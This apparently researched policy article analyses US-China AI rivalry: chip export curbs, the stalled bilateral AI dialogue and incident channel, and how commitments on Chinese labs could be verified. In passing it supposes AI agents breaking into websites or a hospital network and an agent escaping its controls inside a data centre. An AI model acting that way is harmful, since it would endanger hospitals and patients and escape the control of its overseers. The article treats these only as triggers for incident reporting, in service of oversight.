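Kyle Chan of Brookings told VOA that blocking distillation mostly affects post-training, the later stage that refines a model for particular tasks, so it slows updates to existing models. Losing access to rented chips affects pretraining, the long first stage that builds a flagship model's basic abilities. Chan expects the gap between Chinese and American models to widen in the near term.

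The rule also affects Chinese labs unevenly. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said Moonshot and Alibaba depend more on foreign data centres, while DeepSeek and Z.ai have been working with Huawei on systems that use its chips. An order from Beijing could bind all the labs equally, but the American rule gives labs such as DeepSeek an advantage over labs such as Moonshot, which also has to compete with OpenAI.

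A lab waiting for computers may not use the time to test its models. There is no sign in the reports that Z.ai or Moonshot planned extra safety work, and a lab that is already late has more reason to skip some. The delays slow Chinese AI, which helps if the danger lies in how fast abilities grow. But they do little to make labs choose, or Beijing order, limits on what the labs build.

Beijing could undo part of the slowdown by letting in the H200 chips that were piling up in Hong Kong in November. If the labs lose their foreign computing and Beijing still keeps most of those chips out, it will have accepted slower progress on models to help Chinese chipmakers. That would be good evidence that it can tolerate a delay in frontier AI when it wants something else more. If it lets the chips in, fast progress matters more to it than the import curbs have suggested.

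### The dialogue with Washington

The two governments discussed an AI dialogue in May, when Trump visited Beijing. On 20 September, after meeting Vice-Premier He Lifeng, US treasury secretary Scott Bessent said that the dialogue now existed and that Washington had proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that threatened national security (The Straits Times, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*). Xinhua's account of the meeting did not mention any agreement on notification. US trade representative Jamieson Greer said that export controls on chips were not part of the AI talks (Khaama Press, *US Proposes AI Security Hotline With China Ahead of Trump-Xi Summit*). The talks therefore left out the issue that most affects how much China would lose by slowing its labs.

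Trump and Xi met in Washington later that week. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) reports that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement. According to *US, China agree on AI incident channel* (ChinaTechNews, 2026), the White House announced that the two sides would set up an incident channel and hold another exchange on the risks and benefits of advanced AI by November.

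There is little sign of progress after that. On 10 November Bessent said the dialogue would cover how to assess advanced models before deployment and how to keep people in control of them, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that a week later neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Bessent and He do not appear to have held a follow-up meeting on AI at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen that month, and in December the South China Morning Post called the status of both the dialogue and the channel unclear.

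Even for a simple warning system, Triolo said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, each government would first have to require its main AI companies to report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on which were serious enough to pass on. He suggested that a likely trigger for a warning would be an AI agent that breaks into websites in either country. Chan suggested an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

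Lee and Hedlin write in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* that neither country's labs currently report the information that an AI safety channel between the two would need. No American federal law specifically requires AI companies to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities, and bills that would do so have stalled in Congress. China has no such political obstacle, but it splits AI oversight among several agencies and has no specialised central body for AI safety. The NDRC's promised disclosure rules could fill the reporting gap in China if they cover incidents during training.

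### What Beijing could promise and prove

Beijing could offer Washington at least three kinds of promise about its labs, which differ in how much Beijing would have to give up and how easily an outsider could check them.

The labs would lose little business by reporting incidents, and Americans could sometimes check whether incidents were being reported. If a Moonshot agent broke into a hospital network in Ohio, investigators there might trace it, and they would then know whether Beijing had sent a warning. They would not know about an agent that escaped its controls but never left a Beijing data centre.

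In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams that know more about each other's capabilities usually take more risks, because each can see how close its rivals are. If Beijing reported that a Chinese model had defeated a bank's defences, Washington would learn about the model's strength as well as the incident. The two governments could reduce this problem by reporting what happened and who might be affected, without saying how the model did it. Armstrong and colleagues also acknowledge that secrecy makes it harder to build trust, so the governments would still need to share some information.

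Banning certain AI abilities, as Gao suggested, would require tests that both sides trusted. Each side would worry that the other had tested a weakened copy of its model. The American government would also need more testing capacity. Lee and Hedlin put the annual budget of the Commerce Department's AI testing centre at $15 million, compared with nearly $90 million for its British counterpart.

A cap on training would be the clearest limit on development, and Beijing could impose it quickly because officials already decide who may import advanced chips. But a cap on the size of pretraining, a model's first training run, would miss much of the later training. Qian cites estimates by the research firm SemiAnalysis that post-training is projected to grow from about 5% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined computing in early 2024 to 55% by late 2026, while pretraining falls from 67% to 7%. Chinese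 labs may divide their computing differently, but inspectors would still need to count all of a lab's chips and learn what each was doing.

The new American rule could unintentionally weaken such checks. Chip suppliers must now keep records of how foreign data centres vet their customers, including whether those customers are Chinese-owned. While Moonshot trains on rented computers abroad, Washington has some way of learning how much computing power it uses. If the rule drives Moonshot to use Huawei chips in China instead, Washington would lose that source of information and have to rely on what Beijing told it.

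Inspectors inside Chinese data centres could replace it, but they would need protection from China's espionage law, and Beijing would surely ask for the same access to American labs. Lee and Hedlin expect binding agreements that each side can verify to take a long time. At the Hong Kong forum, Gong proposed that the two governments start much smaller, by agreeing on what counts as an AI accident and which accidents they must report. They had not publicly agreed on either by early December.
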